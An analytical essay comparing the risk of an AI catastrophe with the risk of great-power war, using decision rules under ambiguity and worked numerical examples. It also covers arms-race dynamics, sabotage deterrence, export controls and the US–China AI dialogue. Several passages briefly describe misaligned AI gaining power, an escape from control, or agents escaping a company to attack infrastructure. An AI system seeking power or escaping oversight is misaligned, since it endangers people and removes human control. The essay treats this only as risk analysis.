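Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from war is between 1% and 5%, and the chance of one from AI is between 0.4% and 12%. These ranges are simplified, but as in the estimates to 2100 above, the range for AI starts lower and ends higher. Suppose also that a fixed effort can cut either risk by a tenth. That effort would remove between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points of risk if spent on war, and between 0.04 and 1.2 points if spent on AI.

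**Expected value with a best guess.** This rule picks one probability for each danger and chooses the effort that removes the most expected harm. Its main advantage is consistency, since people who follow it obey Savage's principles and never pay to avoid information. An even average of the two ends gives 3% for war and 6.2% for AI, so the effort removes 0.3 or 0.62 points and AI comes first. But someone who averages the ends as powers of ten gets about 2.2% for both, with war ahead by a hair. The rule doesn't settle which average to use. (For expected losses, the ordinary average is the right one if both ends deserve equal weight.)

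**Maximin expected utility.** Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that someone with too little information for one probability should keep a whole set of them. The value of an option is then its expected utility under the least favourable member of the set:

V(option) = the minimum, over all *p* in the set, of the expected utility under *p*

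This explains the choices between the urns, because the known urn gives a 50% chance of winning, while the other might give no chance, whichever colour you choose. The rule also gives a reason to hedge, because a mixture of two equally good options can be safer than either.

In the example, the answer depends on what the person is being cautious about. If they want the largest guaranteed reduction in risk, they choose the war effort, because it removes at least 0.1 percentage points and the AI effort might remove only 0.04. If they want the lowest total risk in the worst case, they choose the AI effort. In that case the risk is 5% from war and 12% from AI, or 17% in total if we simply add them. The war effort lowers the total to 16.5%, and the AI effort lowers it to 15.8%.

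Both results depend on the ends of the ranges, which are usually the least reliable numbers. As a compromise, Ellsberg had suggested averaging the best estimate and the worst case, with more weight on the best estimate the more someone trusts it. Under this rule, with the even averages as best estimates, war comes first on risk removed only if the best estimates get less than 16% of the weight. On total risk, AI comes first at any weight. Ellsberg noticed that a rule like this tends to favour familiar courses of action because their odds seem better known. He added that people may feel sure of those odds only because they have overlooked some "treacherous possibilities", which could also be true of war.

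**Smooth ambiguity aversion.** Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, avoid relying on the worst case alone. They imagine a manager whose experts give different probabilities and who trusts some experts more than others. The manager works out the expected utility under each expert's probability, applies a function φ to each result, and averages them according to how much they trust each expert:

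V(option) = the sum, over all *p*, of (weight on *p*) × φ(expected utility under *p*)

For someone who dislikes ambiguity, φ rises more and more slowly, so a bad result lowers the average more than an equally large good one raises it. If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as ordinary expected value, and as the curve becomes extreme, the rule approaches maximin. Unlike maximin, the rule separates how uncertain people are from how much they dislike that uncertainty.

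If both ends of each range get equal weight and φ is a square root, the war effort is worth a guaranteed reduction of 0.26 points and the AI effort 0.42. If φ is a logarithm, which is more cautious, the two are almost tied at 0.22, and even more caution puts the war effort ahead. For someone who cares about total risk, caution favors the AI effort instead. If a total risk of 16% counts four times as heavily as one of 8%, the war effort is worth 0.28 points and the AI effort 0.82, a wider lead for AI than under the even average.

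**Minimax regret.** Savage also discussed a rule based on regret, which is the gap between what you achieved and the best you could have achieved if you had known the true probabilities. The rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Someone who chose to work on reducing the risk of war would have the most regret if the risk from war were 1% and the risk from AI were 12%. They would have removed 0.1 percentage points of risk when they could have removed 1.2, a regret of 1.1. Someone who chose AI would have the most regret if the risk from war were 5% and the risk from AI were 0.4%, a regret of 0.46. Minimax regret therefore favours AI, whether the person cares about total risk or about how much they remove.

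This rule is flawed because adding an option that nobody would choose can change how it ranks the others. Suppose a third option would remove 1.3 points if the risks were 5% for war and 0.4% for AI, and do nothing otherwise. Its largest regret is 1.2, compared with 1.1 for the war effort, so nobody who follows the rule would choose it. But adding it raises the AI effort's largest regret to 1.26 and leaves the war effort's unchanged, so the war effort now comes first.

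| Rule | War effort | AI effort | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, even average | removes 0.30 | removes 0.62 | AI |
| Maximin, risk removed | at least 0.10 | at least 0.04 | War |
| Maximin, total risk | 0.5 in the worst case | 1.2 in the worst case | AI |
| Smooth, risk removed (logarithm) | worth 0.224 | worth 0.219 | War, barely |
| Smooth, total risk (squares) | worth 0.28 | worth 0.82 | AI |
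| Minimax regret | regret up to 1.10 | regret up to 0.46 | AI |

All figures are in percentage points. The even average, both forms of maximin, and minimax regret all give the same choices with the wider ranges estimated earlier (2% to 11% for war and 1% to 26% for AI).

**Robust decision making.** The fifth rule, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out for RAND in 2003, is closer to a planning method. Analysts test each option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures to find the conditions in which it fails. They adjust the options to fail less often and choose signposts that would lead them to change course. They prefer a plan that works acceptably in most futures to one that is ideal in the most likely one.

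In the example, the AI effort does better whenever the risk from AI is higher than the risk from war. Whatever the true risk of war, the AI effort is therefore the better choice if AI risk is above 5% and the worse choice if it is below 1%. A planner would look for evidence that could move the estimate of AI risk above 5% or below 1%. They would also question the assumption that both efforts cut risk by a tenth. If work on AI were less than about half as effective as work on war, work on war would be the better choice even when the estimates are weighted equally.

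Counting the futures in which each option wins gives every scenario equal weight, so the result depends on which scenarios the planner chooses. If the planner spaces the test cases evenly across both ranges, the AI effort wins in 78% of them. If the planner spaces them by ratio, with as many between 0.5% and 1% as between 5% and 10%, it wins in 49%. Mengesha and colleagues, who apply the method to government plans for AI crises, acknowledge this problem.

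The method appeals to governments because, if most decision rules favour the same responses, a government can act before it has settled how cautious to be. In their pilot, the researchers compared 13 possible government responses under several rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of them. When the researchers counted only measures that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use. They did the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings for each response, so the ranking is only an illustration.

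### Being cautious for the world or for one's own record

The two versions of maximin gave opposite answers in the example because one measured what the effort achieved and the other measured how the world turned out. In *On the desire to make a difference* (2022), Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues argue that people who want to do good often confuse the aim of achieving more themselves with the aim of making the world go better. They imagine Jon, who can help rescue people after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he saves six people and fourteen die, and if it is mild, he saves two and one dies. If Jon hopes for the severe landslide because he would save more people, he cares more about his own part than about the victims.

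People care more about how healthy they end up than about how much health they win back. A patient would rather have a mild illness that took three years of life than a severe one that took twenty, even if six of the twenty could be won back. Similarly, a donor who funds war prevention to be sure of having achieved something leaves the world more exposed to the worst case. Greaves and colleagues claim only that pure concern for others can't explain such a preference, not that it is always wrong.

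They add that many people acting on this preference can together produce a worse result. Suppose each of a hundred donors can either save one person for certain or take a separate gamble with a 50% chance of saving three. If they all choose the certain option, they save a hundred people. If they all gamble, they save 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than a hundred is about 1 in 2,000. This argument is weaker for AI because a hundred donors who fund AI safety are mostly betting on the same unknown, and if AI turns out to be harmless, they will all have wasted their money.

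Aversion to ambiguity therefore doesn't by itself favour working on the better-known risk. People in Ellsberg's experiment could refuse to draw from the unknown urn, but nobody can avoid exposure to the risk from AI. Working to reduce that risk is more like insuring against a bad draw from the unknown urn than betting on that urn, so someone who dislikes ambiguity has an extra reason to do it.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

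Expected value has another problem, which agreeing on the probabilities would not solve. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version of Pascal's mugging, the mugger promises a reward in return for the victim's wallet. However unlikely the victim thinks it is that the mugger will keep the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

Philosophers call it fanaticism to hold that a large enough prize can make any gamble better than a certain benefit, however small the chance of winning. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives. A fanatic would choose it over saving 900 people for certain, even though the gamble would almost certainly save nobody.

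One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. But a society that took 100,000 separate one-in-ten-million risks of extinction would ignore all of them, although together they add up to a 1% chance. Another response is to cap how much any outcome can matter. Someone near the cap would turn down an enormous improvement to avoid a very slight risk. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every theory must be reckless about tiny chances, be excessively timid, or rank options in a way that isn't consistent from one pair to the next.

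None of this matters much at the probabilities in dispute. The lowest figure for AI in the example is 0.4%, or 1 in 250. Aviation regulators require a failure likely to destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. At 0.4%, a catastrophe that kills 800 million people means 3.2 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. At 1%, the lowest figure for war, it means 8 million.

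A single donor faces much smaller probabilities. Paying for a ten-thousandth of the AI effort changes the chance of a catastrophe by between 1 in 25 million and about 1 in 800,000. For war, the change is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 2 million, so the worry about small probabilities applies to both. It would also be odd to support the whole effort but reject every contribution to it.

The objection is stronger against arguments that multiply a very small chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live. Grilo's median estimate for war implies about a 1 in 200 billion chance of extinction by 2100. The expected loss is 0.04 lives if we count only people alive today, but 50,000 if the future could hold ten thousand trillion people. Anyone who relies on so small a probability to prioritize either war or AI needs to address Pascal's mugging, the problem that a tiny chance of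 a large enough loss can outweigh every other concern.

### Weitzman's fat tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that an expected loss can depend almost entirely on the most extreme outcomes. Scientists with limited data on a system can't rule out that it varies far more than they have seen. Allowing for that possibility gives the distribution of losses a fat tail, meaning that the probability falls only slowly as the loss grows.

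Weitzman combined a fat-tailed distribution of losses with a common assumption in economics, that a further loss hurts more the poorer people already are. If the hurt grows fast enough as people approach having nothing, the expected loss is infinite. Under this result, which he called the dismal theorem, the outcome of a cost-benefit analysis can depend on where the analyst cuts off the tail, even when the data contain almost no information about that part of it.

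The power law for wars has a tail like this even without the assumption about poverty. Wars ten times as deadly are only about 70% less likely, so each tenfold step up in size adds about three times as many expected deaths as the step before. The total is limited only by the number of people alive.

William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem holds only when the tail is very fat and dread of the worst outcome grows without limit. A society with such dread would give up almost everything to avoid the slightest chance of a deadly asteroid, which no society does. The theorem also doesn't help rank two dangers, since one infinite loss isn't larger than another.

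If extinction is the largest possible loss, much depends on how likely each danger is to cause it. The superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament implied that a catastrophe from AI is much more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. If the forecasters are roughly right, Weitzman's concern about extreme losses applies more to AI.

### Precaution when both options are dangerous

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule of this kind in public policy. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, they should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures. Applied to catastrophes, this moderate version of the principle supports acting on both AI and war but doesn't help choose between them.

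Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a rule can forbid every option, because doing nothing also carries risks. For example, a treaty that halts work on advanced AI, with signatories threatening force against any state that breaks it, might halve the risk from AI but raise the risk of war by half. A strong precautionary rule would forbid the treaty because it might cause a war, and would also forbid carrying on without it because AI might cause a catastrophe.

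If the risks start at 5% for war and 12% for AI, the treaty lowers their total from 17 percentage points to 13.5. If they start at 5% for war and 0.4% for AI, it raises the total from 5.4 points to 7.7. Whether the treaty is a precaution or a gamble therefore depends on the disputed probabilities, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower rule, which is to prepare for the worst case only if people can't give reliable probabilities, have little to gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. This rule doesn't work for the treaty because it depends on having a safe option, and both signing the treaty and rejecting it could end in disaster.

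One part of precaution still applies, which is to prefer mistakes that people can correct. Governments can lift a pause on AI development if it proves unnecessary, but they could not undo a nuclear war and might not regain control of a superintelligent system. Even a pause may not be fully reversible, since a country that pauses alone might be unable to catch up afterwards.

### When nobody knows the long-run effects

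The rules so far assume that trying to reduce a risk will reduce it. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), asks what to do when we can't tell whether an action will be good or bad overall. She sets aside easy cases in which the possibilities cancel out. Helping someone across the road might eventually lead to a dictator's birth, but it is just as likely to prevent one.

An action's possible benefits and harms don't cancel out when there are specific reasons to expect each and nobody knows how to weigh those reasons. Research that makes AI systems easier to control might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make them more useful and bring dangerous systems sooner. A larger army might deter a rival or provoke it. Forecasters can't assume that such effects are equally likely to help and to harm, and they can't defend an exact probability either.

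Suppose each effort might backfire and raise the risk by a tenth instead of lowering it. If the chance of this is 10% for war and 30% for AI, the expected reduction falls from 0.3 to 0.24 points for war and from 0.62 to 0.25 points for AI, which almost eliminates AI's lead. If no probability of backfiring can be ruled out, the best choice under maximin is to do nothing, because either effort would make the worst case worse. That is a good reason not to rely on maximin alone, since almost any policy could backfire.

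In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen considers a rule that permits an option unless another is better under every probability that seems reasonable. He argues that if the indirect effects are important and obscure enough, this rule can't even rank a charity that prevents malaria above one that grants wishes to sick children. In the example here, each effort is better under some probabilities in the ranges, so the rule permits both.

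Someone who cares mainly about the far future should find this troubling, because nobody can predict most of the effects they care about. It matters less for the narrower question of whether a tenth of humanity will die before 2100, because researchers can check at least some of the things that affect that outcome, such as whether a treaty reduced the number of warheads or a safety technique worked on a more capable AI system.

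## Accounting for the ways each risk changes the other

A treaty that eased tension between the United States and China would probably make war less likely. It might also make an AI catastrophe less likely, because each country would feel less pressure to build dangerous systems before the other did. Someone who ranks the two risks separately and counts only the treaty's effect on war will undervalue it. AI can also cause wars, so a single catastrophe can fall under both risks.

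### How rivalry could cause an AI disaster

Suppose two states are racing to build a superintelligent system. If the winner rushed, it has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it spent an extra year on testing, the chance is 3%. If both states make the same choice, they are equally likely to win. If only one tests, it has a 20% chance of winning. Leaders on both sides consider a rival's safe victory a tenth as bad as a catastrophe. The table shows one state's expected loss, on a scale where a certain catastrophe counts as 100.

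| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **This state tests** | 7.9 | 12.9 |
| **This state rushes** | 7.3 | 10.7 |

Rushing is better for this state whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both rush and each expects a loss of 10.7, although both would be better off testing. If neither side minded losing the race, each would test even if the other rushed. In this example, then, both rush because each fears the other's victory so strongly, and tension makes that fear worse.

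Leaders can start racing a rival because they wrongly believe it is close behind. Early in the Cold War, American analysts wrongly reported that the Soviet nuclear arsenal was larger and more effective than the American one. 80,000 Hours says this mistake helped drive the arms race.

The two states could agree to test, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and went on developing biological weapons for decades. Pathogens that escaped from its laboratories killed dozens of people. Inspectors could find a large data centre more easily than a secret laboratory, but they would struggle to tell what people were doing inside it.

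Rivalry also encourages armies to use AI before they understand it well. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He expects that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A misaligned system could also gain power more easily if an army had already connected it to weapons.

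Tension could have some benefits. Clare has pointed out that frightened states may develop defences faster, and that countries with different policies are less likely to all make the same mistake. He was too unsure of the overall effect to quantify it. For AI in particular, the race is a good reason to expect tension to do more harm than good, because one state's mistake with a superintelligent system could harm everyone.

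### How AI could start a war

AI could make the commitment problem between a rising state and its rival much worse. China's economy took decades to catch up with America's, but a state whose AI could do most people's jobs might pull far ahead in a few years. 80,000 Hours lists three things its rival might fear: faster economic growth, a stronger army, and new allies won by sharing the technology. The leading state could promise not to abuse its advantage, but nothing would make it keep the promise, so its rival might race harder or attack while it still could.

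Leaders would choose a preventive attack only if they believed that the other side was close to success, that success would give it a decisive lead, and that an attack would stop it without unacceptable losses. They have rarely believed all of this about a strong opponent. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. This record is only moderately reassuring, because a superintelligent system might frighten leaders more than a rival's first atomic bomb did.

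AI might also threaten the weapons that deter attack. A nuclear arsenal deters a first strike only if some of it would survive. If a state relies on ten hidden submarines, and an enemy has an independent 50% chance of finding each one, the enemy has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding all ten. If the chance of finding each submarine rises to 90%, the chance of finding all ten is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Better tracking could therefore make little difference for years and then suddenly undermine deterrence. The enemy would still have to destroy all the submarines at nearly the same time, and AI could also help submarines hide. But a state that merely suspected its submarines were exposed might prepare to launch at the first warning, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

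Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked forecasters with excellent records whether the United States or China would make neural networks an essential part of its nuclear command systems by 2028. The median answers were 20% for the United States and 15% for China, but these counted only cases that became public by 2038. One forecaster thought China was more likely than the United States to take this step (70% against 60%), but less than half as likely to have it discovered. The forecasters mostly had in mind uses far more modest than deciding whether to launch, such as cleaning up noisy signals or planning missile trajectories, with older systems running alongside as a check.

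Fighting between AI-directed forces could also escalate before anyone had time to negotiate. This danger is plausible, but nobody can estimate it well yet, because armies have little experience of such fighting and, according to Liao, there are still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war.

AI could prevent some wars too. Leaders sometimes fight because they think a rival is bluffing, and better analysis of satellite images could show them that the rival isn't. The same analysis could help inspectors verify a treaty. Wehsener and colleagues' forecasters gave a 19% chance of a deadly air or sea incident between American and Chinese forces before 2028. They said the chance wasn't higher partly because shooting down a drone kills nobody and better long-distance tracking lets crews keep further apart.

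These benefits may come too late to prevent a war over AI itself. Better treaty inspection takes years to negotiate, and fear of a rival's lead could peak while both sides are still building their systems. Some of the benefits also carry risks, since tracking that helps ships avoid each other can help a navy find a rival's submarines. AI probably raises the risk of war during the race to build it, though it could lower that risk later.

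### Great-power tension as a risk factor

A risk factor is a condition that raises the chance of other catastrophes, whether or not it is a catastrophe itself. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guessed that roughly a tenth of it would disappear if people knew the great powers would not fight each other. By those figures, great-power war adds about 1.7 percentage points of existential risk, although he put the existential risk from nuclear war itself at only 0.1%. Most of the risk he attributes to great-power war therefore comes through other dangers, including AI.

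Clare modeled some of these routes, including nuclear winter, new weapons, a victor who imposes a permanent tyranny, and a second disaster that strikes a weakened world. He estimated the total risk at between 1% and 2% before 2100, with more than 99% of it from weapons that did not exist yet. He thought states would probably invent such weapons, and he put the chance of their using them at 30% to 70% if a great-power war broke out and 5% to 30% if it didn't. If the weapons were used, he estimated a 0.5% to 25% chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe in a war, and a slightly lower chance otherwise.

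With values from within Clare's ranges, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 1.5% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05) if there is a war and 0.27% (0.6 × 0.15 × 0.03) if there isn't, so war makes it more than five times as likely. Both figures are guesses, as Clare says, and several academics he consulted disliked the model because it left out feedback, such as new weapons increasing tension.

Defining a risk factor broadly can also make it look enormous. "Society doesn't take existential risk seriously enough" could account for nearly all existential risk, but nobody would conclude that it is a bigger danger than AI. Risk factors are more useful for working out how much a particular change would help than for comparing dangers.

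To see how, suppose there is a 40% chance of high tension between the great powers. AI has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe if tension is high and 3% otherwise, and for war the chances are 5% and 1%. The overall risks are

AI: 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 3% = 4.2%

War: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%

| | High tension | Otherwise | Overall, 40% chance of high tension | Overall, 30% chance of high tension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
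| AI catastrophe | 6% | 3% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| War catastrophe | 5% | 1% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

Cutting the chance of high tension from 40% to 30% lowers AI risk by 0.3 percentage points and war risk by 0.4. Someone who thinks of diplomacy only as a way to prevent war will miss nearly half the benefit. Achieving the same 0.7-point reduction by working on one danger directly would require cutting AI risk by a sixth or war risk by more than a quarter, though reducing tension may be much harder than either. Bad news about Taiwan should also make people more worried about AI, since learning that tension will be high should raise their estimate of AI risk from 4.2% to 6%.

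This calculation assumes that tension causes the whole difference between the two columns. But rapid AI progress could both raise tension and make AI more dangerous. If that progress explains half of the gap between 3% and 6%, the same diplomacy would remove only 0.15 points of AI risk. Nobody has data that could separate the effect of tension from the effect of rapid progress.

### Counting a war over AI only once

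In the same example, suppose that 0.6 percentage points of the 2.6% war risk come from wars that states would start over AI. Adding these wars to AI's total as well would count them twice, even though they would not happen without AI.

| Where the wars over AI are entered | AI | War | Separate entry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under both | 4.8 | 2.6 | – | 7.4 |
| Under war only | 4.2 | 2.6 | – | 6.8 |
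| Under AI only | 4.8 | 2.0 | – | 6.8 |
| On their own line | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 6.8 |

Only the sum in the first row is wrong, because it counts the 0.6 points twice. All four sums ignore the small chance that separate AI and war catastrophes both happen. The first row is still the right one for estimating how much danger would disappear if nobody built advanced AI, or if the great powers never fought. The choice of row also changes AI's lead over war, from 1.6 points in the second row to 2.8 in the third. Putting the disputed wars on a separate line is usually clearest, since readers can then move them wherever they think they belong.

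The same problem affects real estimates. The AI and nuclear questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament overlapped, so the central estimates for 2100 based on them, 5% for war and 6% for AI, shouldn't be added to get 11%. If one percentage point of each came from the same wars, the total would be 10%. Ord's 10% for AI also overlaps with his figure for great-power war.

Benefits can be counted twice too. If an arms-control group and an AI safety group both claim credit for preventing the same war, a donor who adds up their claims will overestimate what the money achieved.

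Someone could also leave these wars out altogether by taking war risk from a base rate for the past five centuries and AI risk from Carlsmith's six steps. The base rate includes no wars over superintelligent AI, and the six steps cover AI systems that seek power but leave out wars that people start because they fear such systems.

### Deterring a bid for superintelligence by threatening sabotage

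*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using states' fear of a rival's lead in AI to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state which built superintelligence first might dominate every other state, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone, so its rivals would act before finding out which. They could steal information about the project, secretly sabotage its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. A state that expected this would have little reason to try to dominate the others.

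*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which any state that tries to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that something like it already exists. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that nobody is making a secret bid for dominance.

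Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). The two cases do differ in important ways. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an obvious attack, whereas a saboteur has to act first, against a project whose progress is gradual and partly hidden. A state that waits may be too late, which gives it a reason to strike early on poor evidence. Sabotage may also only delay the project, because engineers can keep copies of a system, spread training over many sites and rebuild underground. And a state that has just been attacked will be less willing to spend time on safety.

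The threat of sabotage might still deter a government that thought an attack had only a moderate chance of succeeding, because its data centres cost billions of dollars and it could not be sure how far the fighting would spread. The threat might also persuade both sides to accept inspections, which would be safer than relying on deterrence.

If deterrence failed, whether an attack reduced the total risk would depend largely on the chance of escalation. If a project has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe, and an attack has a 50% chance of ending the project for good, the attack removes 3 percentage points of AI risk. If the attack also has a 10% chance of starting a great-power war, and one such war in ten kills at least a tenth of humanity, it adds 1 point of war risk. At a 30% chance of starting a war, it adds 3 points, which cancels the benefit. A cyberattack that damages some files could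 have a much lower chance than that of starting a war, while bombing a data centre on another great power's soil could have a higher one. The proposal is most convincing if states never have to go beyond quiet sabotage, but nobody can guarantee that they would stop there.

### Policies that reduce one risk and may raise the other

Export controls show the trade-off most clearly. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also tried to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips in data centres abroad. The latest restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models (Anews, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026). A slower rival gives American developers more time, which they could use for testing.

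The controls also make China angrier and less dependent on the United States. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures in November. On 4 December, Beijing warned against a "technological iron curtain". Anews says that Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. As China needs fewer foreign chips, Washington loses some of its influence over China's AI industry, and China would have less to lose from a war that wrecked Taiwan's chip factories.

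In the worked example, suppose that controls cut AI risk by a tenth at any level of tension but raise the chance of high tension from 40% to 50%. AI risk falls only from 4.2% to 4.05%, because the extra tension cancels most of the gain. War risk rises from 2.6% to 3%, so the controls do more harm than good. They would have to cut AI risk by about 16% at each level of tension to break even. The result depends on the assumed rise in tension, and the two governments have held friendly summits as the controls tightened.

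Trying to stay ahead has a similar problem. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A large lead could make AI safer, because a developer two years ahead can spend a year on testing and still finish first. But the developer has to be willing to use the time that way, and a larger lead also gives its rival more to fear.

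An enforced pause could do more than either. If it halved AI risk at each level of tension, it would lower the total in the example unless it pushed the chance of high tension above 78%. If it cut AI risk by only a fifth, that threshold would fall to 53%. Neither figure includes wars fought to enforce the pause. A pause that both governments negotiated and could verify might also lower tension, so how it came about could matter as much as its strictness.

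### The US–China dialogue on AI

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about incidents. The name is misleading, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. In its statement, also quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

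The incident channel could reduce the risk that AI starts a war by accident. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese power stations, Beijing might think the US government was responsible, and Washington would need a fast and credible way to explain. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline for similar reasons in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But a channel can't make the other side believe the explanation, and a government might be slow to admit that its own companies had lost control of their AI agents.

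The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent set out a wider agenda on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. That could help with the testing dilemma, since each state would learn something about whether the other tests. But comparing methods would not let either state check that the other uses them.

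Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip controls. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. According to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese account includes the principle that AI should stay under human control but no specific limits on military systems. Volný also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. If one approval is enough, an army could obey the rule and still let machines choose thousands of targets.

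Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more operations, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November, Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race.

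The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A shared minimum standard would address the race more directly than an incident channel, because each side would give up some speed only if the other did too. But it would be much harder to agree on and check.

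None of these steps limits how capable an AI system either country may build, and the dispute over chips could easily undo the goodwill. Even so, a small reduction in tension would be valuable. In the worked example, lowering the chance of high tension by one percentage point reduces the two risks by a total of 0.07 percentage points. If each catastrophe would kill 800 million people, that is 560,000 fewer expected deaths.

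## Dividing attention and money between the two risks

Even if everyone agreed that AI was the larger risk, an extra dollar might do more good if spent on preventing war. Suppose a million dollars would cut a 6% risk from AI by 0.001 percentage points, or a 5% risk from war by 0.002. Spending it on preventing war would remove twice as much risk, even though war is the smaller risk. Extra effort does the most good where it removes the most risk. How much it removes depends partly on the size of the risk, but also on how many people already work on it and how easily it can be reduced.

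### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

80,000 Hours compares problems by their scale (how much harm is at stake), their neglectedness (how few people work on them) and their solvability, which other writers call tractability. The three fit together in one multiplication:

risk removed by one more person = size of the risk × share of it removed by 1% more effort × percentage one person adds to the effort

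Neglectedness comes in through the last term, since one newcomer adds 1% to a field of a hundred people and 0.01% to a field of ten thousand. The middle term is tractability, which hardly anyone has measured. A common shortcut is to assume that each doubling of effort removes a fixed share *s* of the remaining risk. If a field grows from N₀ people to N, the risk falls from R₀ to

R = R₀ × (1 − s)^log₂(N / N₀)

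With *s* at 10%, doubling the number of people from 1,000 to 2,000 cuts a 5% risk to 4.5%, and cutting the remaining risk by another tenth takes 2,000 more people. These diminishing returns are plausible because the first people in a field tend to take the easiest and most useful tasks. The assumption fails for tiny fields, because a second person joining the first would not remove a tenth of a global risk.

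### How many people work on each risk

80,000 Hours assumed that the US government employs 250,000 people on matters broadly related to great-power war, that think tanks and universities employ another 10,000, and that 5% of this effort goes to the issues that matter most. That makes about 13,000 people. The 5% is a guess, and using 2% or 10% would give 5,200 or 26,000. Including other countries could double or triple the figure. For AI, 80,000 Hours had earlier counted about 400 people.

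The AI figure is out of date. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The count covers only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses many university researchers, though it also includes some staff who work on other things. 80,000 Hours thinks the true number is a few thousand.

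These counts use different methods. 80,000 Hours arrived at its figure for war by taking 5% of the people in the broader field. Doing the same with everyone working on AI security, reliability and regulation might give a much larger number for AI. The people in the war field also have conflicting aims, since some want larger arsenals and others want smaller ones.

Suppose each doubling removes 10% of either risk, and take the central estimates of 5% for war and 6% for AI as the chance of a tenth of humanity dying by 2100. A hundred more people would then have these effects:

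| Field | People there now | Risk removed by 100 more (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| War | 13,000 | 0.006 |
| War, other countries included | 39,000 | 0.002 |
| AI, old count | 400 | 0.20 |
| AI, 2025 count | 1,100 | 0.08 |
| AI, "a few thousand" | 3,000 | 0.03 |

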